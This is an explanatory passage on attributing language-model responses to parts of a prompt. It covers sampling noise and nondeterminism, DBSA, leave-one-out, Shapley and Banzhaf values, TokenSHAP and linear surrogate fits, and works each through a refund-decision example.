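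A second comparison in the same study gives some support to this explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the scores by cosine similarity, which depends mostly on the largest scores. On the questions, the text-only measures had cosine similarities of 0.77 to 0.86 with log probability, with entailment slightly ahead of BERTScore as the closest. The text-only measures may therefore find the most important words more reliably than the rank correlations suggest. However, the cosine similarities are not directly comparable with the rank correlations, because lists of mostly positive scores tend to have a high cosine similarity anyway.

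The researchers recommend log probability when it is available. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input and measured the change in the response in several ways, and scores based on log probability did well on every measure. Other comparisons depend more on the measure used, which matters when testing whether an attribution is faithful.

They also asked the 88 practitioners in their survey to compare highlighting based on BERTScore with highlighting based on log probability. The practitioners saw news articles with the important passages highlighted, next to DistilBART's summaries. The BERTScore version was chosen by 57% as the better explanation of how the model had produced the summary, and the log probability version by 35%. The practitioners also preferred the BERTScore version, by 64% to 31%.

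Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that text-only access may sometimes lose nothing compared with full access to the model's probabilities. The survey is weak evidence for this because, as the researchers acknowledge, it measured how faithful the explanations seemed. Participants could not see what happened to the summary when a highlighted passage was removed. BERTScore may have done well because it favours passages similar in meaning to the summary, which readers would expect to matter.

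### Why one response per prompt is not enough

At ordinary temperatures, chance differences between responses can look like effects of removing part of the prompt. Suppose the model answers "6 pm" in 80% of its responses to a prompt with 50 parts, and none of those parts affects the answer. If the user generates one response with each part removed, about ten of the 50 responses will give an answer other than "6 pm" by chance, and the ten parts removed in those cases will wrongly look important.

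Comparing single responses can just as easily hide a real effect. If removing a part lowers the share of "6 pm" responses from 80% to 50%, a single response will still be "6 pm" half the time, and the part will then appear to have no effect. Random responses also cause problems for Shapley values, which average a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts.

Responses from commercial APIs vary even when the temperature is set to zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

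According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model can give different outputs for the same request because servers process requests from many customers together in batches. The size of the batch affects how the graphics chip splits up its sums, and it depends on how busy the server is, which a customer cannot see or control. If the server receives exactly the same set of requests, it produces exactly the same output, so the variation does not come from the chip's parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

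The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is most probable when two are almost tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. The model then generates every later token from different preceding text. *The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different responses. After the lab replaced the relevant calculations with versions that don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 were identical.

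Users who run an open model themselves can use this solution. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the lab's approach became part of SGLang, a program for running models. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that other programs of this kind have begun to adopt it. Customers of a closed model have to rely on the provider. Some APIs accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but Hydari and Iqbal point out in *The Token Not Taken* (2026) that a seed usually cannot remove variation from the server.

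Rounding also affects log probabilities slightly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much the top token's probability varied between runs at each of three fixed batch sizes. For four open models on competition mathematics problems, the average standard deviation was between about 0.003 and 0.006 in BF16, a common low-precision number format. For a token with a probability of 0.5, a shift of 0.005 changes the log probability by about 0.01. A difference of 0.01 between two parts therefore means little, although an effect of 2.77 is far larger than this variation.

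Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined where this variation occurs. They ran four open models from different companies on general-knowledge test questions, each time in a batch with other questions. In all four models, token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. A response is therefore most likely to change at points where no token has a probability near 1. Longer responses are more likely to change because they contain more of these points.

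At temperature zero, the amount the text changes is a poor guide to the size of an edit's effect, even when the response is perfectly repeatable. An edit may greatly lower the response's probability without changing the text. If two answers have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a trivial edit can reverse their order and change the whole response. Sampling many responses at an ordinary temperature gives a better estimate of the effect, although the scores then describe the model's behaviour at that temperature.

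The user should also send the original prompt many times, since the response under investigation is only one random sample. If responses to the original prompt have an average pairwise similarity of 0.90, a similarity of 0.90 after an alteration is no evidence of an effect. Sending the original and altered prompts in random order also helps, because changes in the server's load then affect both about equally.

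### How many responses are needed

The number of responses depends on how small an effect the user wants to detect. Suppose the original prompt leads to a particular answer 50% of the time and an altered prompt leads to it 60% of the time. The user wants a test with a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting this one. For shares p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the standard approximation for the number of responses to each version is

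m = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Here p̄ = 0.55, so

m = [1.96 × 0.704 + 0.842 × 0.700]² / 0.01 ≈ 388

The user therefore needs about 390 responses per version of the prompt. The number falls quickly for larger effects:

| Share with original prompt | Share with altered prompt | Responses per version |
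|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,570 |
| 50% | 60% | about 390 |
| 50% | 70% | about 93 |
| 50% | 80% | about 39 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many responses. Testing many parts of the prompt also increases the number needed. If 50 parts have no effect, a 5% error rate produces two or three false discoveries on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each part is then tested at 0.1%, and distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 840 responses per version.

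Given these numbers, it seems best to concentrate on large effects. Forty responses per version are enough to find a part that changes the answer in at least a third of cases, and users usually most want to know about those parts.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

The share of responses works when the user can name the answer of interest. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), the method of Rauba and colleagues, is for open-ended responses. It compares a whole collection of responses to the original prompt with a collection of responses to an altered one. The published version works as follows:

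1. Split the prompt into words, numbers and punctuation marks.
2. Find a few near neighbours for each word. Rauba and colleagues asked GPT-4 for synonyms, which worked better than an older word-embedding model. For "Defendant" they list "Accused", "Respondent" and "Litigant".
3. Sample responses to the original prompt and to each prompt with one word swapped. The code generates 40 per prompt by default, and the experiments used a temperature of 1.
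4. Convert every response into an embedding.
5. Compare responses to the same prompt with each other, which shows how much they vary by chance. Then compare responses to the original prompt with responses to the swapped one.
6. Combine these comparisons into one number, the energy distance, which is the word's score.
7. Calculate a p-value, the probability of a score at least this large if the swap had no effect.
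8. Average the scores and p-values over the word's neighbours and over all the places where the word occurs.

If d is the distance between two embeddings, y₁ to yₘ are the responses to the original prompt and y′₁ to y′ₘ are the responses to the swapped prompt, the energy distance is

E = (2/m²) Σₐ Σ_b d(yₐ, y′_b) − (1/m²) Σₐ Σ_b d(yₐ, y_b) − (1/m²) Σₐ Σ_b d(y′ₐ, y′_b)

E is twice the average distance between responses in different collections, minus the average distance between responses within each collection. If responses to different prompts are 0.16 apart on average and responses to the same prompt are 0.10 apart, E = 0.32 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.12. If the swap makes no difference, all three averages are about the same and E is close to zero.

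The p-value comes from a permutation test. The code pools all 80 responses, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 40 and recalculates E. It does this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large as the observed value. This step requires no assumptions about how the model generates responses and no further API calls.

### Problems with DBSA, and how to fix them

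The basic design is sound because it measures the effect of a swap against the model's ordinary variation. Several details need care, however.

The paper's formula for the energy distance uses a similarity function where it should use a distance, which reverses the sign of the score. For example, if distances of 0.16 and 0.10 become similarities of 0.84 and 0.90, the result is 1.68 − 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.12 instead of 0.12. Larger effects get more negative scores, so the permutation test would give strong effects p-values near 1. The main code gets the sign right because it uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the code is a better guide than the formula for anyone writing their own version.

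With cosine distance, E can detect a shift in the average response but not a change in spread. This is because, if every embedding has a length of 1, E simplifies to the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two collections. Suppose the original responses all recommend a medium dose, and after a swap half recommend a low dose and half a high one. If the average embedding stays the same, E will be zero. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance avoids this problem. The choice may not matter much in practice, since Rauba and colleagues found that cosine, Euclidean and one other distance ranked words similarly.

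The averages within each collection include each response's comparison with itself, which always gives a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1. This makes the responses to one prompt look more alike than they are. If 40 responses are really 0.10 apart on average, the formula gives 0.0975, and E then averages 0.005 when the swap has no effect. The shuffled values contain the same error, so the p-value is still valid, but the scores the user sees are slightly too high. Leaving out the self-comparisons and dividing by m(m − 1) removes the error.

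Forty responses form 780 pairs, but they are still only 40 independent pieces of evidence, and one unusual response affects 39 of the pairs. The main code handles this correctly by shuffling the responses. The paper also offers an alternative that shuffles the individual entries of two lists of numbers. If those entries are similarities between pairs, this method treats them as independent and will usually make the p-values too small.

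An average of p-values is not a p-value, and it can hide a strong effect. If three synonyms give p-values of 0.001, 0.40 and 0.70, the average is 0.37. A word that occurs twice gets a single score, so a "not" that matters in one sentence gets the same score as a "not" that doesn't matter in another. Reporting each swap separately is better.

Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as the change in the responses divided by the size of the change to the word. Their algorithm omits the division, so a word with only distant synonyms will tend to score higher than one with close synonyms, even if the model relies on both equally.

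DBSA tests every word in the prompt. If it swapped each of 60 words once and no swap had an effect, about three words would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.0008, but 500 shuffles cannot produce one that small. At least 1,200 shuffles are needed, and the extra ones take only computing time.

A test that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives advice about a patient, and none of the five highest-scoring words has a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that DBSA confirms the model's stability, but 40 responses per version could easily be too few to detect a moderate effect on the advice. By the calculation above, that many responses can reliably detect only a large change in how often a particular answer appears, such as from 50% to 80%. This comparison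 is rough because DBSA uses a different measure.

### Do different models depend on the same words?

Rauba and colleagues also used DBSA to compare seven models. The rank correlation between the word scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. GPT-4's correlations with the other five models were between −0.07 and 0.04, so its ranking was essentially unrelated to theirs. The highest correlation between any two models was 0.44, between Mistral-7B, a general chat model, and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image-generation prompts.

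The researchers interpret these low correlations as real differences in what the models are sensitive to. They may be right, but random error in the scores would also lower the correlations. Suppose the true correlation between two models is 0.7, and repeating the whole analysis on either model gives scores that correlate at only 0.2 with the first set. The expected correlation between the two models is then about 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the same as the figure for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

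The paper shows that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilizes as the number of responses increases, which is some evidence against pure noise. Running DBSA twice on the same model, with fresh responses each time, would check for noise more directly. If the two sets of scores agree closely, a low correlation with another model probably reflects a real difference. If they don't, the scores are too noisy to compare models or to rank the words for a single model.

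## Removing parts one at a time, and Shapley values

After measuring how much the response changes for several altered prompts, the user needs to turn those measurements into one score for each part of the prompt. The simplest way is to remove each part in turn. This can mislead when parts repeat or depend on each other, and the best-known remedy is Shapley values, which come from game theory.

### A refund request

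Suppose a shop uses a model to decide on refunds, and a prompt contains four sentences:

- A: The customer bought the kettle a week ago.
- B: The receipt is seven days old.
- C: The shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase.
- D: The customer's name is Maria Lopez.

Every altered prompt also contains the question of whether to approve the refund. The model approves it in 90% of responses when the prompt contains C and at least one of A and B, and in 10% otherwise. The response measure is the share of responses that approve, and the value function v gives this share for each subset of sentences kept in the prompt, so v(B, C) = 0.9 and v(A, B) = 0.1. For now, we assume the user knows these shares exactly.

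### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a part by the change when that part alone is removed:

score(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

Removing C lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.1, so C scores 0.8. Removing A, B or D leaves the share at 0.9, so each of them scores 0. That is expected for D, since the name has no effect. But the model does need evidence that the purchase was recent, and A and B each score 0 only because the other still provides it. Removing both lowers the share to 0.1. A user who saw only the scores might conclude that the purchase date was irrelevant, or might delete both sentences because neither seemed necessary.

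Leave-one-out can also count one effect twice. If the prompt had never contained B, removing either A or C would lower the share to 0.1, and each would score 0.8. The scores would add up to 1.6, although A and C together raise the share by only 0.8.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In attribution, the members are the parts of the prompt, and the value function gives the earnings. For a given order, the parts are added one at a time, starting with none, and each addition changes the value by some amount. A part's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

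D never changes anything, so only the order of the other three sentences matters:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 |

A and B now get some credit, because in some orders one of them is added before the other and completes the case for a refund.

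The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same parts come before part i. For a prompt with n parts,

φ(i) = Σ_S w(S) × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every subset S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. Adding A changes the value only when S contains C but not B, so only {C} and {C, D} contribute to the sum. Each has a weight of 1/12, so φ(A) = 2 × (1/12) × 0.8 = 0.133.

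Lee (2022) points out that the Shapley value is the only way of scoring that satisfies a particular set of rules, or axioms. In plain words, the usual ones are:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full prompt's value and the value with every part removed. Here, 0.533 + 0.133 + 0.133 + 0 = 0.9 − 0.1.
- Symmetry: two parts that always add the same amount get the same score.
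- Null player: a part that never changes the value scores 0.
- Linearity: if a response measure is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Other sets of rules lead to the same formula. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaces the last two rules with a monotonicity rule. Under this rule, if a part adds at least as much to every subset with one model as with another, its score for the first model must be at least as high.

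### Why exact values are rarely practical

Every subset has a positive weight in the formula, so changing any subset's result can change the scores. The user therefore needs results for all 2ⁿ subsets. The refund prompt has 16 subsets, but a prompt with 20 parts has 1,048,576.

The usual solution is to sample. The documentation for the open-source library Captum describes the most common version, *Shapley Value Sampling*. This method adds the parts one by one in a random order, records the change each part makes, and averages each part's changes over many orders. One order takes n + 1 prompts and gives a contribution for every part. Another method samples subsets. For part i, it picks a random size between 0 and n − 1, then a random subset of that size without i, and measures the value with and without i.

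Both methods give the right answer on average, but with few samples they can be far off. In the refund example, A contributes in only one order in six. With ten random orders, A has a 16% chance of never contributing and wrongly scoring 0. With 100 orders, the standard error of its score is about 0.03, even with exact values of v. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* estimates that computing Shapley values takes at least a couple of hundred calls to the model.

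More efficient estimators exist. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) combines random sampling with a fitted model, such as one built from decision trees. In tests on eight datasets, the method's error was up to 6.5 times lower than that of sampling orders.

### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapted this approach to language models that return only text. Their method works as follows:

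1. Split the prompt into n tokens or longer pieces, and record the model's response to the full prompt.
2. Make n altered prompts, each with a different part missing.
3. Add a random selection of other subsets. A setting called the sampling ratio fixes the total as a share of the 2ⁿ − 1 possible subsets.
4. Send each altered prompt to the model and calculate the cosine similarity between the new response and the original.
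5. For each part, average the similarities for the prompts that contain it, and subtract the average for the prompts that don't.
6. Normalize the scores.

As printed, the algorithm never carries out step 3, because it caps the number of subsets at n and step 2 already uses all n. The paper describes random subsets elsewhere, so this is probably a misprint.

The similarity in step 4 uses TF-IDF vectors, which represent a text by its words and give rare words more weight. This takes little compute, but an added "not" may lower the similarity only slightly, as with embeddings. Unlike embeddings, TF-IDF also misses paraphrases, so "The refund is approved" has a similarity of 0 to "Yes, we can pay you back".

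Despite its name, TokenSHAP doesn't estimate Shapley values. The preprint (Horovicz and Goldshmidt) describes the correct method of sampling subsets, but step 5 of its algorithm instead takes the average score of subsets that contain a token and subtracts the average score of those that don't. If the user sends every possible subset, including the empty one, this difference equals the Banzhaf value, which gives all subsets equal weight. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) explains that Shapley weights depend on subset size and that Banzhaf values generally violate efficiency. In the refund example, the Banzhaf values are 0.6 for C and 0.2 each for A and B, which add up to 1.0 instead of 0.8.

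With only the prompts from step 2, TokenSHAP's score before normalization is

n/(n − 1) × (leave-one-out score − average leave-one-out score)

This always ranks the parts in the same order as leave-one-out. In the refund example, C scores 0.8, and A, B and D each score −0.267. Adding random subsets can help with redundancy, but the prompts with D may happen to contain C more often than the prompts without D, which gives D a positive score although it has no effect. A proper Shapley estimator avoids this by comparing the same subset with and without D.

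The paper doesn't say how it normalizes the scores. An adaptation of the TokenSHAP code on Hugging Face rescales them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The top part therefore scores 1 even if every difference is noise, and scores aren't comparable between prompts. The adaptation also stores the displayed scores by word, so a repeated word keeps only the score of its last occurrence.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt ran two experiments. In the first, they inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models, and checked whether the original words scored higher than the inserted ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words itself. Random scores gave a gap of 0.017, which must reflect chance or the normalization, since random scores should favour neither group. TokenSHAP's gap was 0.016 larger than the random one,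 and the paper gives no margin of error.

In the second experiment, the researchers compared scores from samples of different sizes with what they call the true Shapley values. When the sample included every prompt with one part missing, agreement stayed fairly stable even at sampling ratios of 0.1 and 0. Without those prompts, small samples mostly added noise. The "true" values probably came from the same difference between averages. If so, the experiment shows how well a sample reproduces the method's own full result, but not that this result is a Shapley value. The abstract also reports better agreement with human judgments, but neither experiment involved human ratings.

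*AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the same method to the tools available to an AI agent, to show which ones matter to its responses.

### When responses are random

The Shapley axioms assume that each subset of parts has one fixed value, but when responses vary by chance, two measurements of the same subset may disagree. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which axioms survive for four ways of computing scores:

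| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new response for every comparison | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Shapley value with caching (storing each subset's result and reusing it) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Sliding window | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Leave-one-out | Fails | Holds | Holds |

Efficiency depends on terms cancelling when the contributions are added. In the order C, A, B, the contribution of C is v(C) − v(no parts), and that of A is v(A, C) − v(C). The two v(C) terms cancel only if they are equal, so if v(C) is measured twice and comes out as 0.10 and then 0.15, the sum is off by 0.05. Caching removes this error by using the same measurement both times.

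The other two axioms hold only conditionally, as Naudot and colleagues note. For example, a part scores 0 if adding it never changes the observed results. Because responses are random, the observed results usually do change, even if the part has no effect. Suppose the user generates one response for each of the 16 subsets of the refund prompt and counts it as 1 if it approves and 0 if it doesn't. The standard deviation of D's score is then 0.17, which is larger than A's true score of 0.133. Caching doesn't reduce it, because each subset appears only once in the calculation for D. With 40 responses per subset, the standard deviation falls to 0.027.

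The sliding window approximates Shapley values with fewer model calls. It takes a few neighbouring parts at a time, calculates their Shapley values while keeping all other parts in the prompt, and averages each part's scores over the windows that contain it. A window of one part gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the prompt gives the full Shapley value. With a window of two, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.2, although they do the same job. This is because A is at the edge of the prompt, so it appears in only one window. If C stood between A and B, no window would contain both, and each would score 0.

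Naudot and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-4.1 mini by asking for a likely diagnosis from a list of symptoms, with each symptom as a part. They compared each method's scores with uncached Shapley values. Across lists of different lengths, the cached version agreed with these most consistently, leave-one-out varied the most, and a window of three fell in between. With 4 to 10 symptoms, running time grew exponentially for both full Shapley methods and roughly linearly for the other two. These results are mainly illustrative, because the study covers only one model and the uncached Shapley values were themselves noisy.

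The researchers warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. They also note that averaging several responses per subset reduces noise but doesn't restore efficiency if the user draws new samples for every comparison. A user can avoid both problems by generating many responses for each subset, caching the average, and reporting how much the responses varied.

*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for scoring the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, avoids repeated generation. It divides the original answer into key points, has a language model judge how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from those judgments. The scores are more stable than those from regenerating and judging a new answer for every subset of sources. But a source can support an answer that the model would have given without it, so the scores are closer to corroborative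 than to contributive attribution.

### Using only nearby parts

Chen and colleagues need fewer model evaluations because they assume that a word's effect depends mostly on the words around it. One of their examples is the film review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." On its own, "not" is neither positive nor negative, but it reverses the meaning of the nearby words "heartwarming" and "entertaining". Their method, L-Shapley, scores each word with the Shapley formula, using only the word and up to k neighbours on each side. For n words this takes about 2²ᵏ × n evaluations. With 50 words and k = 2, that is 800 instead of about 10¹⁵.

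Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. Roughly, L-Shapley will on average be close to the full Shapley value if distant words reveal little more about a word once its neighbours are known, whether or not the model's output is also known. Long prompts can easily break this condition. For example, the refund rule may be in a policy at the top and the purchase date in an email several pages below.

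In the original version, each evaluation removes everything outside the neighbourhood, so the model receives only a fragment of the prompt. MExGen's version, L-SHAP, keeps the distant parts, removes only nearby ones, and limits how many it removes at once. This seems better suited to chat models, because the altered prompts stay closer to the real one. Both versions work with any response measure and without access to the model's internals.

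The improvement over leave-one-out may be small in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested leave-one-out and L-SHAP by removing the highest-scoring parts of a text, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the response changed. L-SHAP did better for seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but its biggest lead was only 57.0 to 54.9. The test used news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs, which probably contain less repetition than a set of retrieved documents on the same subject.

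### Speeding up Shapley values for long documents

Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, wanted Shapley values for prompts with thousands of tokens. They combined several techniques:

- Tiers. Like MExGen, the method works from large parts to small ones, here from documents to sentences to words.
- Speculative decoding. Altered prompts often produce a response that has already appeared. The method stores earlier responses and checks in one pass whether the model would generate one of them again. It generates a new response token by token only if the check fails.
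- Sparse attention. The model skips some of the calculations that relate tokens to each other, which saves memory and time on long inputs.
- In-place encoding. Some models process each document separately before combining them. The method does this once per document and then changes only which results the model combines.

A customer of a closed API can use the tiers, which only require altering the prompt, but not the other techniques, which require control of the model. The tiers alone still provide much of the speedup. For T5-XXL, the largest model tested, standard sampling with 100 random orders took 20.3 hours for a prompt with ten documents. Tiers reduced this to 2.0 hours at the fastest setting, and adding speculative decoding reduced it to 1.1 hours. Speculative decoding helped more with the smaller T5-large, where the time fell from 12.3 hours to 49 minutes with tiers and to 10 minutes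 with both. On a third model, in-place encoding cut document-level scoring from over five minutes to less than nine seconds.

TextGenSHAP's scores also differ from ordinary Shapley values. When a part is added, the method compares the probability of each possible answer before and after, and keeps only the increases. A text-only user could estimate these probabilities by counting responses, but the estimates would vary by chance. Because the method ignores decreases, a part with no effect would then tend to get a positive score.

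Enouen and colleagues also used the scores to rank documents by how useful they were for answering questions. They evaluated the rankings with a summary measure of how many relevant documents appeared near the top. On the Natural Questions dataset, Shapley weights raised this measure from 84.2 to 88.5, and Banzhaf weights to 88.6. The choice between the two may matter little when the user needs only a ranking.

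### Which score to use

The methods give quite different scores for the refund prompt:

| Method | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Sliding window of two | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| L-Shapley, one neighbour each side | 0 | 0.133 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.533 |
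| Same, but keeping distant parts | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.333 |

Leave-one-out is the right score for finding out what would happen if a part were removed. A developer who wants to shorten the prompt can remove A without affecting approvals, as its leave-one-out score of 0 indicates. Its Shapley value of 0.133 might suggest that removing it would lower the approval rate by 13 percentage points. Leave-one-out also suits security questions, such as whether an agent would still have sent an email if a suspicious sentence had been removed from its prompt.

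Shapley values are better for dividing credit. If A and B came from two publishers and the shop paid them according to their scores, neither publisher would earn anything under leave-one-out, even though the model needed one of them. With Shapley values, the publishers would earn equal amounts, and the scores would add up to the total effect.

A user who wants to know which evidence a response depended on may not need Shapley values. Running leave-one-out and then removing suspected duplicates together would show that the refund depends on C and on at least one of A and B. This describes the model's behaviour more fully than four Shapley values do.

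### Objections to Shapley values

A common objection is that Shapley values depend on prompts nobody would write. The formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so nearly empty prompts count as much as nearly complete ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation for "not" includes the fragment "It not heartwarming", which might make no sense to a person or a model. Their second method, C-Shapley, uses only unbroken runs of words. Scoring whole sentences instead of words also helps, but a prompt cut to two of its twenty sentences is still unusual.

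A second objection is that very different behaviour can produce the same scores. A model that starts at a 10% approval rate and adds 13.3 percentage points for A, the same for B, and 53.3 for C, whatever else the prompt contains, would have the same Shapley values as the model in the refund example. But removing A would lower this model's approval rate and leave the original model's unchanged. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list the assumption that contributions add up as a limitation of Shapley values. The formula works for any value function, though, and loses the information about interactions when it averages them into one number per part.

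The scores also depend on how the user divides the prompt. If A and B form one part, that part and C score 0.4 each. If A and B are separate parts, they score 0.267 in total and C scores 0.533. A third sentence showing that the purchase was recent would raise C to 0.6. Repeating the evidence therefore makes the rule seem more important relative to it. Grouping sentences that make the same point before scoring them is a reasonable fix, but the user has to notice the repetition first.

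Defenders of Shapley values mostly appeal to the axioms. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies a version of Shapley values to financial text, argues that the axioms make the scores reliable, though it names the amount of computation required as a notable limitation. Its argument is strongest when the model's output is itself a measure of risk, because the goal is then to divide a total among its sources. Naudot and colleagues more modestly consider Shapley values a reasonable choice, because the principles are well established and there is some evidence that the values are useful. They accept that attribution scores are approximations and that people may find the standard charts hard to interpret. The axioms determine how to divide a total fairly, but not what would change the response, which is usually what someone debugging a prompt wants to know.

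## Fitting a simple model to many altered prompts

A developer debugging a prompt wants to know how the model would respond if certain parts were missing. The developer can send the model many altered prompts, each with a random selection of parts removed, and fit a simple formula that predicts the results. The formula's weights serve as attribution scores.

Most methods use a linear formula. If zᵢ is 1 when part i is in the prompt and 0 when it is missing, the fitted model predicts the value

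v̂(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where b is a constant and wᵢ is the score of part i. The procedure is:

1. Draw random subsets of parts to keep.
2. Send each altered prompt to the model and record the response measure, y.
3. Find the constant and weights that minimize Σ π(z) (y − v̂(z))². The sum runs over the altered prompts, and π(z) sets how much each one counts.
4. Use the weights as the scores.

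Many versions add a penalty, λ Σ |wᵢ|, to the sum in step 3. This variant, called LASSO, sets the weights of parts with little effect to exactly zero.

### How well a linear model fits the refund prompt

In the refund example, approval depends on the refund rule (C) and at least one of the two sentences showing a recent purchase (A and B), while the customer's name (D) has no effect. Fitting a linear model to all 16 subsets, with equal weight on each, gives C a score of 0.6, A and B 0.2 each, and D 0, with a constant of −0.1. These scores are the Banzhaf values, which an equal-weight fit to every subset always produces.

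The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the results that the fitted model explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − v̂)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average result. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse. For the refund prompt, R² is 0.73. The table shows where the errors are, leaving out D because D changes nothing.

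| Sentences kept | Actual approval rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | −10% |
| A or B alone | 10% | 10% |
| A and B | 10% | 30% |
| C alone | 10% | 50% |
| C and one of A and B | 90% | 70% |
| A, B and C | 90% | 90% |

The worst error is for C alone. A linear model has to give C the same effect in every prompt, but the rule has no effect unless the prompt also shows when the purchase took place. The developer might well want to know what deleting A from the full prompt would do, and the model gets this wrong too. It predicts that approvals would fall to 70%, when they would stay at 90%.

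*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) found a similar fit in two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers had the models complete "3+2=" after every subset of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, combined with either no instruction or one of seven, for a total of 8,192 prompts. A regression without interaction terms explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples made both models perform worse, but correct ones did not always help.

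When the user has results for only a sample of subsets, R² should be measured on altered prompts that were not used to fit the model, because a model with four weights and a constant can usually fit the results from five altered prompts perfectly, even if the responses are pure noise.

### LIME, KernelSHAP and C-LIME

The best-known methods of this kind differ mainly in which altered prompts they use and how much each one counts.

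*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain the predictions of any classifier. LIME gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, because it is meant to describe the classifier's behaviour near that input. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, it picks at random how many parts of the input to change, with every number from one to all of them equally likely. By default it uses thousands of altered inputs, regardless of how many parts the input has.

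Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this approach with Shapley values. Their KernelSHAP method uses the following weight for a prompt that keeps k of n parts:

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. With these weights, a fit to all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values, and a fit to a sample estimates them. The formula divides by zero for the full and empty prompts, so the fitted model has to match those two results exactly. Nearly full and nearly empty prompts also get large weights. With 20 parts, a prompt missing one part has almost 50,000 times the weight of a prompt missing ten.

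C-LIME, part of the MExGen framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, adapts LIME to expensive language models. It uses a set number of altered prompts for each part of the original prompt, for example ten, and changes only a few parts at a time. Changing so few keeps the altered prompts close to the original, which the researchers say makes the scores more accurate for prompts near it.

These choices matter even when the model's behaviour is known exactly. Each row below comes from a linear fit to the refund prompt:

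| Altered prompts used | A | B | C | D | 
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16, equal weights | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All 16, KernelSHAP weights | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0 |
| At most two sentences removed, equal weights | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.759 | −0.041 |
| At most one sentence removed | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

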